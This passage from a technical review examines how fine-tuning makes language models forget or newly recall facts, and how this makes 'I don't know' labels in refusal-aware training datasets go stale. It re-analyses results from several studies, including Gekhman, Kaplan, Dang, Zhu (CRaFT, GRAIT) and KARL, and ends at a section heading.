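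They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to 1.7 points, and attention-only training reduced it to 0.9. So the problem isn't confined to lists of trivia questions, though the drop was about half as large here.

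Self-distillation would solve only half of the problem with labels. Known facts stay known, but unknown facts still become known almost as often as before.

### Losses that come before any learning

In the experiments above, models lost old facts while they learned new ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found a different order in *How do language models learn facts?* (March 2025). They trained a very small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer.

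They then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones, and it needed much longer training to learn those. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

As soon as the model had learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning first has to undo those predictions, and the large corrections damage what the model has stored. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data, a technique known as replay, helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this damage.

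PaLM 2-S showed no comparable collapse. It took 48 training steps per epoch, so its best epoch came after roughly 240 to 480 steps. At that point, even when fine-tuned only on Unknown examples, it answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions. The difference may be due to the small model having trained only on biographies, or to the training settings. Either way, we can't always use the number of new facts a model has learned to estimate how many old ones it has lost.

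In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues also found large losses early. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained the model on 2,000 of these people, so that those facts became known, and left the other 1,000 unknown. They used half of the known people to build fine-tuning questions and kept the other half for testing.

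The researchers fine-tuned the baseline model on known people for all four attributes. They then replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. After only three epochs, accuracy on that attribute for the test people was less than half the baseline's. Accuracy also fell for the other attributes and for real questions from EntityQuestions.

When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the questions about an attribute and kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly at first and then sharply as unknown facts came to dominate, but even a few unknown facts led to a severe loss once those known examples were removed. Removing known examples also takes away practice with that kind of question, so some of this loss may not come from the new facts. Still, the pattern fits the results from PaLM 2-S, where the damage was also worse than a linear trend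 would predict when no Known examples were left. Dang and colleagues repeated their key experiments on Llama3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B-Base, the newest model in any of the studies in this section.

### Why new facts displace old ones

Schulman conjectures that the cause is behavioural, in that the model learns a habit of guessing. If so, unfamiliar facts should do similar damage whatever they are about.

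Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each place was in, using between a thousand and a million places. The places had either names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out known facts dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never dropped by more than 4 points, however many places were used.

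They then took 10,000 places and made the names gradually less name-like by swapping in random pieces. The more closely the model's internal representation of the new names resembled its representation of real cities, the more it forgot:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
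| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a simple memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W that links the two, and the model's score for answer y to a question about x is:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ · W · kₓ

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Now suppose it takes one training step on a new subject n whose answer is a. To a first approximation, the score of every answer y for an old subject x changes by:

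Δs_y(x) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨kₙ, kₓ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. The first inner product depends on which answer the step promotes, and the second on how similar the new subject is to the old one. If "Bergadena" has a vector like Milan's, then learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" overtakes "Italy", and the model gets Milan wrong. The model first loses facts it held by only a small margin, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

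The equation only predicts which types of name will do more damage, not how much. And the experiment doesn't fully rule out the behavioural explanation. A model can easily tell random identifiers from place names, so it might learn to guess only when it sees an identifier. That would also leave its answers about real cities unchanged and make the effect weaken gradually as names became easier to tell apart.

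Researchers also disagree somewhat about which part of the model goes wrong. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns in their small model changed very little during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention. They conclude that the damage is mostly in the feed-forward layers. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to the person's name in the question. When they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute. Both findings may be right, because the models and data are very different.

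Dang and colleagues also examined which questions were affected most, using tasks that required a short chain of reasoning. Training on unknown facts lowered performance by 25.6% on the same task, by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Refusal-aware datasets often contain thousands of questions that differ only in the name, so losses could spread easily among them.

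### Counting moves in both directions

In February 2025, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues counted gains and losses in knowledge separately in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. They sorted 21,036 questions by how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them correctly across ten prompts, which gave 2,732 HighlyKnown, 3,931 MaybeKnown and 14,373 Unknown questions. Then they trained the model on between 1 and 3,000 of the Unknown facts for ten epochs and sorted all the questions again.

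This table shows the most extreme moves:

| New facts in training | Unknown to HighlyKnown | HighlyKnown to Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 111 | 409 |
| 50 | 241 | 392 |
| 100 | 185 | 314 |
| 500, each with one known fact added | 748 | 802 |

Training on ten facts made the model always fail 409 questions it had always answered correctly before, or 15% of all such questions. With 500 new facts, the share was 29%. The gains include the trained facts themselves, but ten trained facts can explain at most 10 of the 111 gains in the second row.

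Some of the moves have simple explanations. The initial model refused about 15% of the questions, and after training it almost never refused. In the runs with ten or more new facts, between 10% and 21% of the moves from Unknown to HighlyKnown involved questions that the initial model had refused. Many of the losses after training on ten facts came from a few answers that the model had started to give far too often, such as "Alençon", a town in France, which it gave 9,393 times. The learning rate was 100 times the one used for PaLM 2-S. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but such a small dataset may still have made the training unstable.

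Pletenev and colleagues also report moves of any size between the three categories. In 28 of their 30 training set-ups, the share of questions that moved down was larger than the share that moved up. Both exceptions were runs with 3,000 new facts and added known ones. They don't say what these are shares of, which affects the conclusion. At the start, 6,663 questions could move down and 18,304 could move up. With 500 new facts and nothing added, the shares were 0.195 down and 0.096 up. If each is a share of the questions that could move in that direction, about 1,300 questions moved down and 1,760 moved up, which is a net gain. The counts in the table don't have this problem, and they show more losses than gains in every run the paper lists. In a small check on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with one new fact per run, gains were larger than losses in all four set-ups.

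### When a label goes stale

A refusal-aware dataset leaves out the answers to its "unknown" questions, so these results don't apply to it directly. But developers often train on such data together with general instructions, which may contain the missing facts. A lenient labelling rule also leaves in many answers that the model barely knows. A label then goes out of date when the model learns the answer to an "I don't know" question from other data, or when learning new facts makes it forget an answer that was used as a label.

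Answer labels are less likely to go out of date than "I don't know" labels, because repeated training on a correct answer helps the model retain it. In the main run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model ended up answering 99.0% of the known training questions correctly, but only 78.0% of the known questions outside the training data. Answer labels are therefore more likely to be wrong early in a run, before the model has trained on them, or when developers save them and reuse them for a later round of training. Repeated training on an "I don't know" label offers no such protection, because it trains the model away from the answer.

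More of the labels go out of date as the run gets longer, but epochs are a poor measure of its length. PaLM 2-S peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or about 31,000 to 61,000 examples, counting repeats. Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked after one to two epochs, or 16,000 to 32,000 examples, with a learning rate five times as high. By then, both models had learned few of the Unknown facts, so most of the original labels would still have been right. By the end of training, PaLM 2-S had learned all of the Unknown facts in its training data and Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned 94.6% of them, so nearly every "I don't know" label based on the initial model would have been wrong.

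The order of the data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on unknown facts and then on a small set of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the people in the test set came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples evenly through the run worked less well. Many of the facts the model seemed to have lost must therefore have still been in the model, and a label that was wrong in the middle of the run could be right again by the end.

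## How answers improve without being trained on

Training on an "I don't know" label never shows the model the answer to the question. If the model becomes able to answer it anyway, the answer must have come from pre-training or from other examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Three possible explanations

Suppose the initial model gives "Ines Calloway" in four of ten answers to the Aldburn library question. With a threshold of 0.5, the question gets the label "I don't know". After fine-tuning on other questions, the model gives the name in seven or eight of ten answers.

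The model may have learned the task format. Perhaps four of the original ten answers were correct, one gave a wrong name, and five described the building. Fine-tuning on thousands of short answers teaches the model to reply with a name. If the descriptions disappear and the ratio of correct to wrong names stays the same, correctness rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

Alternatively, the model may have concentrated its probability on an answer it already gave fairly often. Suppose the initial model always replied with a name, giving Calloway a probability of 0.4 and six other people 0.1 each. If fine-tuning has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, Calloway's probability rises to 0.73. Such concentration only helps reliably when the right answer is already the most probable one.

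The model may also have inferred the fact from related ones. For example, the fine-tuning data might include the facts that Calloway designed Aldburn's town hall and that one architect designed all of the town's public buildings.

| Explanation | Where gains should appear | What should remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Format learning | Questions the initial model refused or answered in the wrong form | Showing the initial model solved examples before testing it |
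| Concentration | Questions the initial model sometimes got right | Testing only questions it never got right |
| Inference | Any question whose answer follows from the training data, even one it never got right | Taking the related facts out of the training data |

More than one of these can happen in the same run, and a count of improved questions, such as Zhu and colleagues' 69%, doesn't show which ones did. A gain on a question the model never got right doesn't prove inference either, because the model may have had hidden knowledge of the answer.

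### How training on one question affects another

Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for these side effects in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it for the first token of an answer. For a small training step, it is:

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here x is the training question, y is its target, x′ is some other question, η is the learning rate, and π(· | x′) is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible first token for x′. The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

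- G is the error on the training question. For the ordinary fine-tuning loss, it is the model's current probability for each token, minus 1 for the target token.
- K measures how far a parameter change made for x also moves the model's scores for x′. It is large when the model processes the two questions in similar ways.
- A turns changes in scores into changes in log probability, taking into account that the probabilities must still sum to one.

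Kaplan and colleagues' memory equation has the same structure. They used it to explain how learning about an invented place can spoil the answer for a real one, but the same effect can also improve answers. Suppose a model starts half of its answers with "The", while every training target starts with a name. Each training step lowers the score of "The", including on untrained questions for which K is large. Each step also raises the score of a name, but the name changes from step to step, so no single name gains much on an untrained question. After thousands of steps, the model rarely starts with "The", and most of that probability has moved to the names it already associated with each question. The Aldburn answer can improve this way even if no training example mentions Aldburn.

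### Evidence for format learning

If fine-tuning mostly teaches format, the training answers shouldn't need to be right. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B. (This is a different Ren from the co-author of the formula.) They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and found out what each initial model knew by giving it solved examples followed by the question. They then built three training sets of equal size:

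- questions the model had got right, with the correct answers
- questions it had got wrong, with the correct answers
- the same questions it had got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers

They added an equal amount of general instruction data to each set and trained for three epochs. The table shows how much better the models scored after training on each of the other two sets than after training on correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Each figure is an average over the 16 combinations of model and subject, calculated from the paper's results.

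| Test questions | Trained on correct answers it already gave | Trained on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same dataset | +11.3 points | +5.2 points |
| MMLU, same subject | +14.6 points | +9.8 points |
| MMLU, other subjects | +10.2 points | +7.0 points |

(The paper's text gives 14.57 instead of 10.2 for the last row, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

Training on the model's own wrong answers gave better results than training on correct but unfamiliar answers in 45 of 48 comparisons. The wrong answers can't have taught the model the correct answers it gave in the test, so it must have learned those elsewhere, most likely in pre-training. But these comparisons don't include the initial model's score, so they don't show that training on wrong answers improved the model. The correct but unfamiliar answers may have done more damage. After training on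 them, LLaMA-2-7B scored only 28% to 37% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Ren and colleagues also found that a tuned model scored higher the more its answers agreed with those the initial model gave after seeing solved examples. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge that such examples could already reveal. If so, developers who include solved examples when they label their data should get fewer stale labels.

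Format seems to matter in larger training runs too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after various kinds of post-training, the training that developers do after pre-training. It measured two kinds of change on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Forgetting is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right.

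Lucky guesses inflate both counts, so they subtract an estimate of the changes due to chance. They assume that a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the k options at random. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 wrong ones, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions, where a is the accuracy. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers in the other test gives:

chance changes = (1 − a_before) · (1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

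The correction for guessing is the same in both directions. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 130 answers turning wrong and 30 turning right. The 200 wrong answers in the first test imply about 67 lucky guesses. In the second test 30% of answers are wrong, so about 20 of those 67 should turn wrong by chance. Subtracting 20 from each count leaves 110 answers that turned wrong and 10 that turned right. In the paper's example, accuracy also falls from 80% to 70%, and uncorrected forgetting is 10%. The paper gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.

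The correction is too small if the model does guess at random. Suppose a model doesn't change between the two tests and scores 70% on both. In the first test, it makes about 100 lucky guesses per 1,000 questions. In the second, it guesses again on those questions and gets 75 wrong, but the formula subtracts only 30. The unchanged model would therefore appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers and gained another 4.5%.

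Real models often repeat the same wrong answer, which makes chance changes rarer. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, is close to a control in the study because Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed it. Its corrected figures are 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Noise is probably larger for smaller models, which know fewer of the answers.

This table gives the range of corrected totals for each type of post-training:

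| Type of post-training | Models | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code or mathematics | 5 | 4.2–6.3% | 6.4–12.9% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 7.4–11.4% | 6.7–13.0% |
| Reasoning training, starting from a model without instruction tuning | 5 | 6.7–15.4% | 5.4–21.4% |
| Reasoning training on little data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 5 | 5.8–9.1% | 2.6–7.7% |
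| Reasoning training on much data, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 7 | 1.4–9.7% | 1.3–28.8% |

An overall accuracy score can hide most of these changes. Instruction tuning raised the corrected accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.6 points, from 54.5% to 55.1%, but 11.4% of answers changed from wrong to right and 10.8% changed from right to wrong.

Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to format. Models without instruction tuning often need carefully written prompts to use what they know, while instruction-tuned models can do so with simple ones. Format also partly explains the losses, because some code models put their answers inside Python code, which made them hard to extract. When the researchers gave such models solved examples first, they found far less forgetting.

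These results are weaker evidence about factual recall. In Llama-3.1-8B the largest gains were in mathematics (19.3%) and logic (17.0%), and the models reasoned in writing before answering, so they may have gained reasoning skill rather than access to facts. In the study's knowledge group, 10.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and 20.6% from right to wrong. Even that group includes object counting and reading comprehension as well as general knowledge. Some post-training data may also have contained the tested facts, in which case those gains would come from ordinary learning.

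### Evidence from questions of different difficulty

Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment is a better test of concentration, because it sorted the test questions, whose facts were not in the fine-tuning data, by how well PaLM 2-S knew the answers beforehand. This table shows accuracy on each category of test question at the best epoch, after training on sets of equal size:

| Training examples | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
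|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Natural mixture of all four | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

Training on MaybeKnown instead of HighlyKnown examples raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. That is about 250 more correct answers, since roughly a quarter of the 10,481 test questions were MaybeKnown. Both training sets used the same short-answer format, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the model already gave the HighlyKnown answers so reliably that training on them changed little, while the MaybeKnown examples gave it practice at retrieving facts it recalled less reliably.

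Gekhman and colleagues don't give the initial model's average accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, so we can't tell how much of the 60.1% or the 69.9% is an improvement. The starting point is clearer for WeaklyKnown questions, because all ten of the initial model's greedy answers to each one were wrong. The tuned models got 6.5% to 14.1% of these questions right at their best epochs, and training on WeaklyKnown examples for 50 epochs raised this to 17.2%. Some of these may not be real gains, since the initial model might have answered correctly if given an eleventh prompt.

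Accuracy on Unknown questions never rose above 3.2%, which it reached after 50 epochs of training on Unknown examples. So fine-tuning changed many answers to questions the initial model sometimes got right, but very few to questions it had never answered correctly in 170 attempts.

The effect on refusal labels therefore depends heavily on the labelling rule. The next table applies three rules to the model trained on the natural mixture, using the accuracies above and the share of training questions in each category.

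| Rule for the label "I don't know" | Questions with that label | Share of them answered correctly after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never right in 170 attempts | 34% | 1.8% |
| Never right in ten greedy answers | 51% | about 6% |
| Not right in all ten greedy answers | 76% | about 26% |

These are estimates for questions that were not in the training data. The model had trained on correct answers, including ones it didn't know, rather than on refusals. Under the third rule, the initial model could already answer many of the questions some of the time, so those labels were doubtful from the start, and fine-tuning did not cause all of the 26%.

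These figures come from PaLM 2-S alone, and Kaplan and colleagues' results on newer models concern losses instead.

### Rewarding the model's own correct answers

Reinforcement learning can produce much larger gains than ordinary fine-tuning. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, present a method for teaching models when to abstain, but the relevant result here is one of their baselines, which rewards only correct answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from the training portion of Natural Questions with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal gets 0. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

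advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. Training uses the reference answer only to grade the model's answers, so the model never trains on it directly.

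This makes GRPO good at strengthening answers that the model already produces occasionally. If the model is right 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight answers is right. At 5% the chance is 34%, and at 1% it is 8%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO, points out that the training answers change at every step, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps using the same ones.

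| Test | Initial model correct | Initial model refused | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning | Correct after rewarding correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% | 6.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 1.3% | 70.2% | 76.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 55.8% | 0.3% | 53.4% | 66.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 81.7% | 0.3% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

The initial model refused to answer 6.0% of the Natural Questions test, and after GRPO it refused none. Even if all of those refusals had become correct answers, accuracy would have reached only 44.7%. It rose 11.6 points higher than that, and those points must come from wrong answers becoming correct. The training curves fit this, since refusals disappeared early while accuracy kept rising.

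The same isn't true of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. The model initially refused 32.5% of the questions, so it could have gained all 14 points just by attempting those questions. Its share of wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

Overlap between training and test questions could also inflate the result, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Gao and colleagues tested on the validation portion of Natural Questions and don't report checking whether it repeats questions from the training portion. However, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 40.0%, even though it used the same training data and showed the model the reference answers directly. Llama also improved by 10.2 points on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that wasn't part of the training.

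A more serious concern is that the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged the answers in both training and the test. Llama-3.1-8B may have learned to word its answers in ways this judge marks as correct. The gain was only 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, where wording matters less, although accuracy there was already high. Using a different judge for the test would show how much of the gain depends on this one.

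The test used greedy decoding, so the gain can't come just from the model giving its most probable answer more often. On many questions, a right answer must have become more probable than a wrong one. In some cases, this could happen simply because the model settles on one wording of the right answer. The initial model might spread its probability for that answer over several wordings, such as "Calloway", "Ines Calloway" and "the architect Ines Calloway", while a single wording of a wrong answer is more probable than any of them. Sampling many answers from the initial model and adding up the wordings that mean the same thing would show how often this happens.

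If the judge's marking is sound, many labels based on the initial model would go out of date in such a run. With one greedy answer per question, the initial model failed on 61.3% of Natural Questions. A net gain of 17.6 points means that the model learned to answer at least about 29% of those questions correctly. For ordinary fine-tuning, the net gain of 1.3 points implies a minimum of only about 2%, though the actual share may be higher if the model also got some questions wrong that it had previously got right. Ordinary fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because it trained the model on many answers it didn't know. A run on known answers alone would make a fairer comparison.

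Both models date from 2024. Newer models may already have had more reinforcement learning of this kind before release, so they could gain less from more of it.

### Inference from related facts

None of these experiments was designed to test for inference. Gekhman and colleagues' 3.2% comes closest to an upper limit, but only for one dataset, EntityQuestions. That dataset consists of separate facts about different people, places and works, so PaLM 2-S had little in the training data from which to infer a missing answer.

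Even the 3.2% has other possible explanations. For example, the question "Where is Benedict located?" was classed as Unknown. The initial model answered it with the names of US states, while the reference answer was Hubbard County. Training on similar questions could teach a model the answer format, in this case to reply with a county, and some of its guesses would then be right.

A proper test would need invented facts, like those Zucchet and Dang and their colleagues used, so that the answer couldn't have come from pre-training. One model would train on facts that together imply a missing answer, and a control model would train on the same number of unrelated facts. If only the first model could then give the answer, it must have inferred the answer. Such inference matters most for developers who mix refusal data with general instructions or documents on the same subjects, because these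 additions are more likely to contain the related facts. Even a label based on 170 failed attempts could then go out of date.

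## Rehearsal runs that forecast which facts will shift

The share of labels that go out of date varies so much with the model, the data and the labelling rule that developers can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment. In October 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed CRaFT, a method that includes forecasting the changes for a particular model and dataset. They first fine-tune a copy of the model briefly, a step they call "rehearsal training". They then check which questions the copy answers better or worse than before, and use the results to choose the data for the real run.

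### The procedure

1. Test the initial model on every question in the source dataset, and record its correctness and certainty on each. The prompts include five solved examples for MMLU and three for TriviaQA.
2. Pick about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with high certainty. For TriviaQA, both measures must be at least 0.995. For MMLU, correctness must be at least 0.99.
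3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these questions and their correct answers for three epochs.
4. Test the copy on every question in the same way as before.
5. Record how much correctness and certainty changed on each question.
6. Discard the copy, and start the real fine-tuning from the initial model.

With ten sampled answers per question, the TriviaQA threshold requires all ten to be right and almost identically worded. MMLU needs no separate certainty threshold, because if one option has a probability of 0.99, the other three share 0.01, and certainty can't be lower than about −0.07, where 0 is the maximum. Of the 14,042 MMLU questions, 1,629 passed this filter for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

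The paper prints the formula for the change in correctness as the copy's correctness minus the initial model's *certainty*. This must be a misprint. Certainty on multiple-choice questions is never above zero, so the printed formula would show a rise on practically every MMLU question, and the paper counts a rise on only about a third of them. The appendix describes the intended quantity:

change in correctness = correctness after rehearsal − correctness before rehearsal

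The change in certainty is calculated in the same way, from the two certainty scores.

### Why the rehearsal uses only known material

If the rehearsal data included correct answers to unknown questions, the copy would learn some of them directly. Accuracy on those questions would then improve in the rehearsal but not in the real run, which trains the model to answer them with "I don't know". Learning new facts would also displace old ones, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Zhu and colleagues therefore use questions that the model already answers correctly and reliably. They argue that fine-tuning mostly refines and activates knowledge the model already has, and that such data lets them observe the model's natural adjustments.

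The rehearsal trains the copy on questions without solved examples, but both tests include such examples, so less of the measured change should come from learning the format and more from changes in recall.

A drawback of known material is that it may change the model very little. When a model gives the right option a probability of 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, and a training step barely moves the parameters. A rehearsal with a low learning rate could produce a copy almost identical to the original.

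### How many questions changed

Zhu and colleagues counted the changes for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with four sizes of rehearsal set per dataset. Correctness started below 0.5 for 5,175 MMLU questions and for 42,457 of the 87,622 TriviaQA questions. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, covers the questions that started at 0.5 or above.

| Dataset | Rehearsal examples | Rose, of those starting below 0.5 | Rose, of those starting at 0.5 or above |
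|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 3,318 (64%) | 1,494 (17%) |
| MMLU | 500 | 3,252 (63%) | 2,056 (23%) |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 3,571 (69%) | 1,169 (13%) |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 3,551 (69%) | 838 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 5,102 (12%) | 4,086 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 5,034 (12%) | 4,154 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 5,061 (12%) | 4,158 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 9,553 (22.5%) | 1,749 (4%) |

Zhu and colleagues take the 69% as confirmation that questions shift from unknown to known during fine-tuning. But a question that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 counts the same as one that goes from 0.4 to 0.9, though only the second would get a different label. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many questions crossed 0.5.

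### What the MMLU counts show

Sampling luck can't explain the 69% on MMLU, but the last column is inconsistent with a general improvement. With 1,000 rehearsal examples, correctness rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above. Since two computed probabilities are rarely identical, it must have fallen on most of the others. Over the whole dataset, correctness rose on 34% of the questions.

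One possible explanation is that the copy became less certain about everything. Suppose the initial model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.90, the right one 0.06, and the other two 0.03 and 0.01. If the rehearsal has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the right option rises to 0.17, and the model still picks the wrong one. If the right option instead starts at 0.90 and the wrong ones at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the same change lowers the right option to 0.65. Correctness would mostly rise on questions where it started low and fall on those where it started high, even though the model had learned nothing.

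It would be a little surprising if training on confident answers made a model less confident. Instead, some of the questions that rose may really have become answerable while others were forgotten. The recorded changes in certainty would help decide between these explanations, but the published counts omit them. Accuracy before and after the rehearsal would also help, because flattening the probabilities in this way never changes which option comes first.

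### What the TriviaQA counts show

On TriviaQA, each question's correctness score comes from ten sampled answers, so some scores would rise by chance even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the initial model has a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt for about a quarter of the 42,457 low-scoring questions, and no chance for the rest. By the calculation for repeated tests, about 47% of that quarter, or 12% of all the low-scoring questions, would score higher the second time. The true mix of rates is unknown, but an unchanged model could plausibly produce the 12% in the table.

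The share also stayed at 12% when the rehearsal set grew from 200 examples to 3,000. If the rehearsal had caused the rises, fifteen times as much training should have made some difference. The settings point the same way. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had a maximum learning rate of one millionth (10⁻⁶) in this rehearsal, and it trained on questions it had already answered correctly ten times out of ten. (The total number of rises is exactly 9,188 for both 200 and 1,000 examples. With random sampling such a tie is unlikely, so one of the figures may be a copying error.)

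The run with 8,000 examples, by contrast, probably did change the model. An unchanged model would again have shown about 12%, and this run produced about 4,500 more rises than that. Rises among the better-known questions dropped from 9% to 4%, so the run may also have pulled scores towards the middle.

CRaFT's standard rehearsal uses 1,000 examples, so for this model on TriviaQA it may have sorted questions largely by chance. That may not be true of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Zhu and colleagues rehearsed with a learning rate 20 times as high, but they give no counts for it. Testing the initial model twice would have shown directly how many rises to expect from sampling alone. Rehearsing twice with different random seeds would also help, because real changes should mostly affect the same questions both times.

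### How well the rehearsal matches the real run

Even a precise measurement of the copy would only be useful if the real run changed the model in a similar way. The two runs differ a great deal, as the settings for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA show:

| | Rehearsal | Real run |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Targets | 1,000 answers | 2,000 answers and 8,000 refusals |
| Prompt | Asks for a simple answer | Also tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
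| Maximum learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000008 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 |

The real run uses ten times as many examples as the rehearsal and eight times the learning rate, so it probably changes the model far more. The two runs are more similar on MMLU, where they have the same maximum learning rate and the real run uses five times as many examples. But there too, the real run has four refusals for every answer.

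The refusals could reverse some of the forecasts. Training on "I don't know" for one question also makes that response more likely for similar questions, so the model could improve on a question in the rehearsal but get worse on it in the real run.

One reason to leave refusals out of the rehearsal is that a model that has learned to say "I don't know" scores zero on a question whether it has lost the answer or is only declining to give it. The rehearsal avoids this ambiguity because it measures what the model can answer without being taught to decline. Researchers could also avoid it when testing a model from the real run by comparing only the probabilities of the four option letters, or by counting only the responses that attempt an answer.

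Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test, so the accuracy of their forecasts is unknown. Models trained with CRaFT scored better overall than models trained by the standard procedure at every rehearsal size tested. But CRaFT also selects examples by certainty, so the scores reflect the whole selection method, not just the forecast.

Several of the same researchers later developed a method that takes the refusals into account. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, estimate how a training step on one example would affect another from their gradients. A gradient lists how the loss on an example would change if each parameter changed slightly. For a training example o and another example u, the estimated influence is:

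influence(o, u) = η · ⟨∇L(o), ∇L(u)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A positive value means that training on o lowers the loss on u. For each "I don't know" example, the method calculates how strongly that example would teach the model to refuse other unknown questions, and subtracts how strongly it would teach the model to refuse known ones. Examples with a larger difference get more weight in training. To save computation, the method calculates gradients only for a small set of added LoRA parameters, then compresses those gradients.

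This replaces the rehearsal run, but it estimates where refusals will spread, not which unknown questions will become answerable. The formula could be adapted to estimate the latter by using the correct answer as the target for u and the real training data for o. The estimate would still be based on the initial model's gradients and is only accurate for small steps, so it would probably get worse as the run went on.

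### Retesting saved checkpoints

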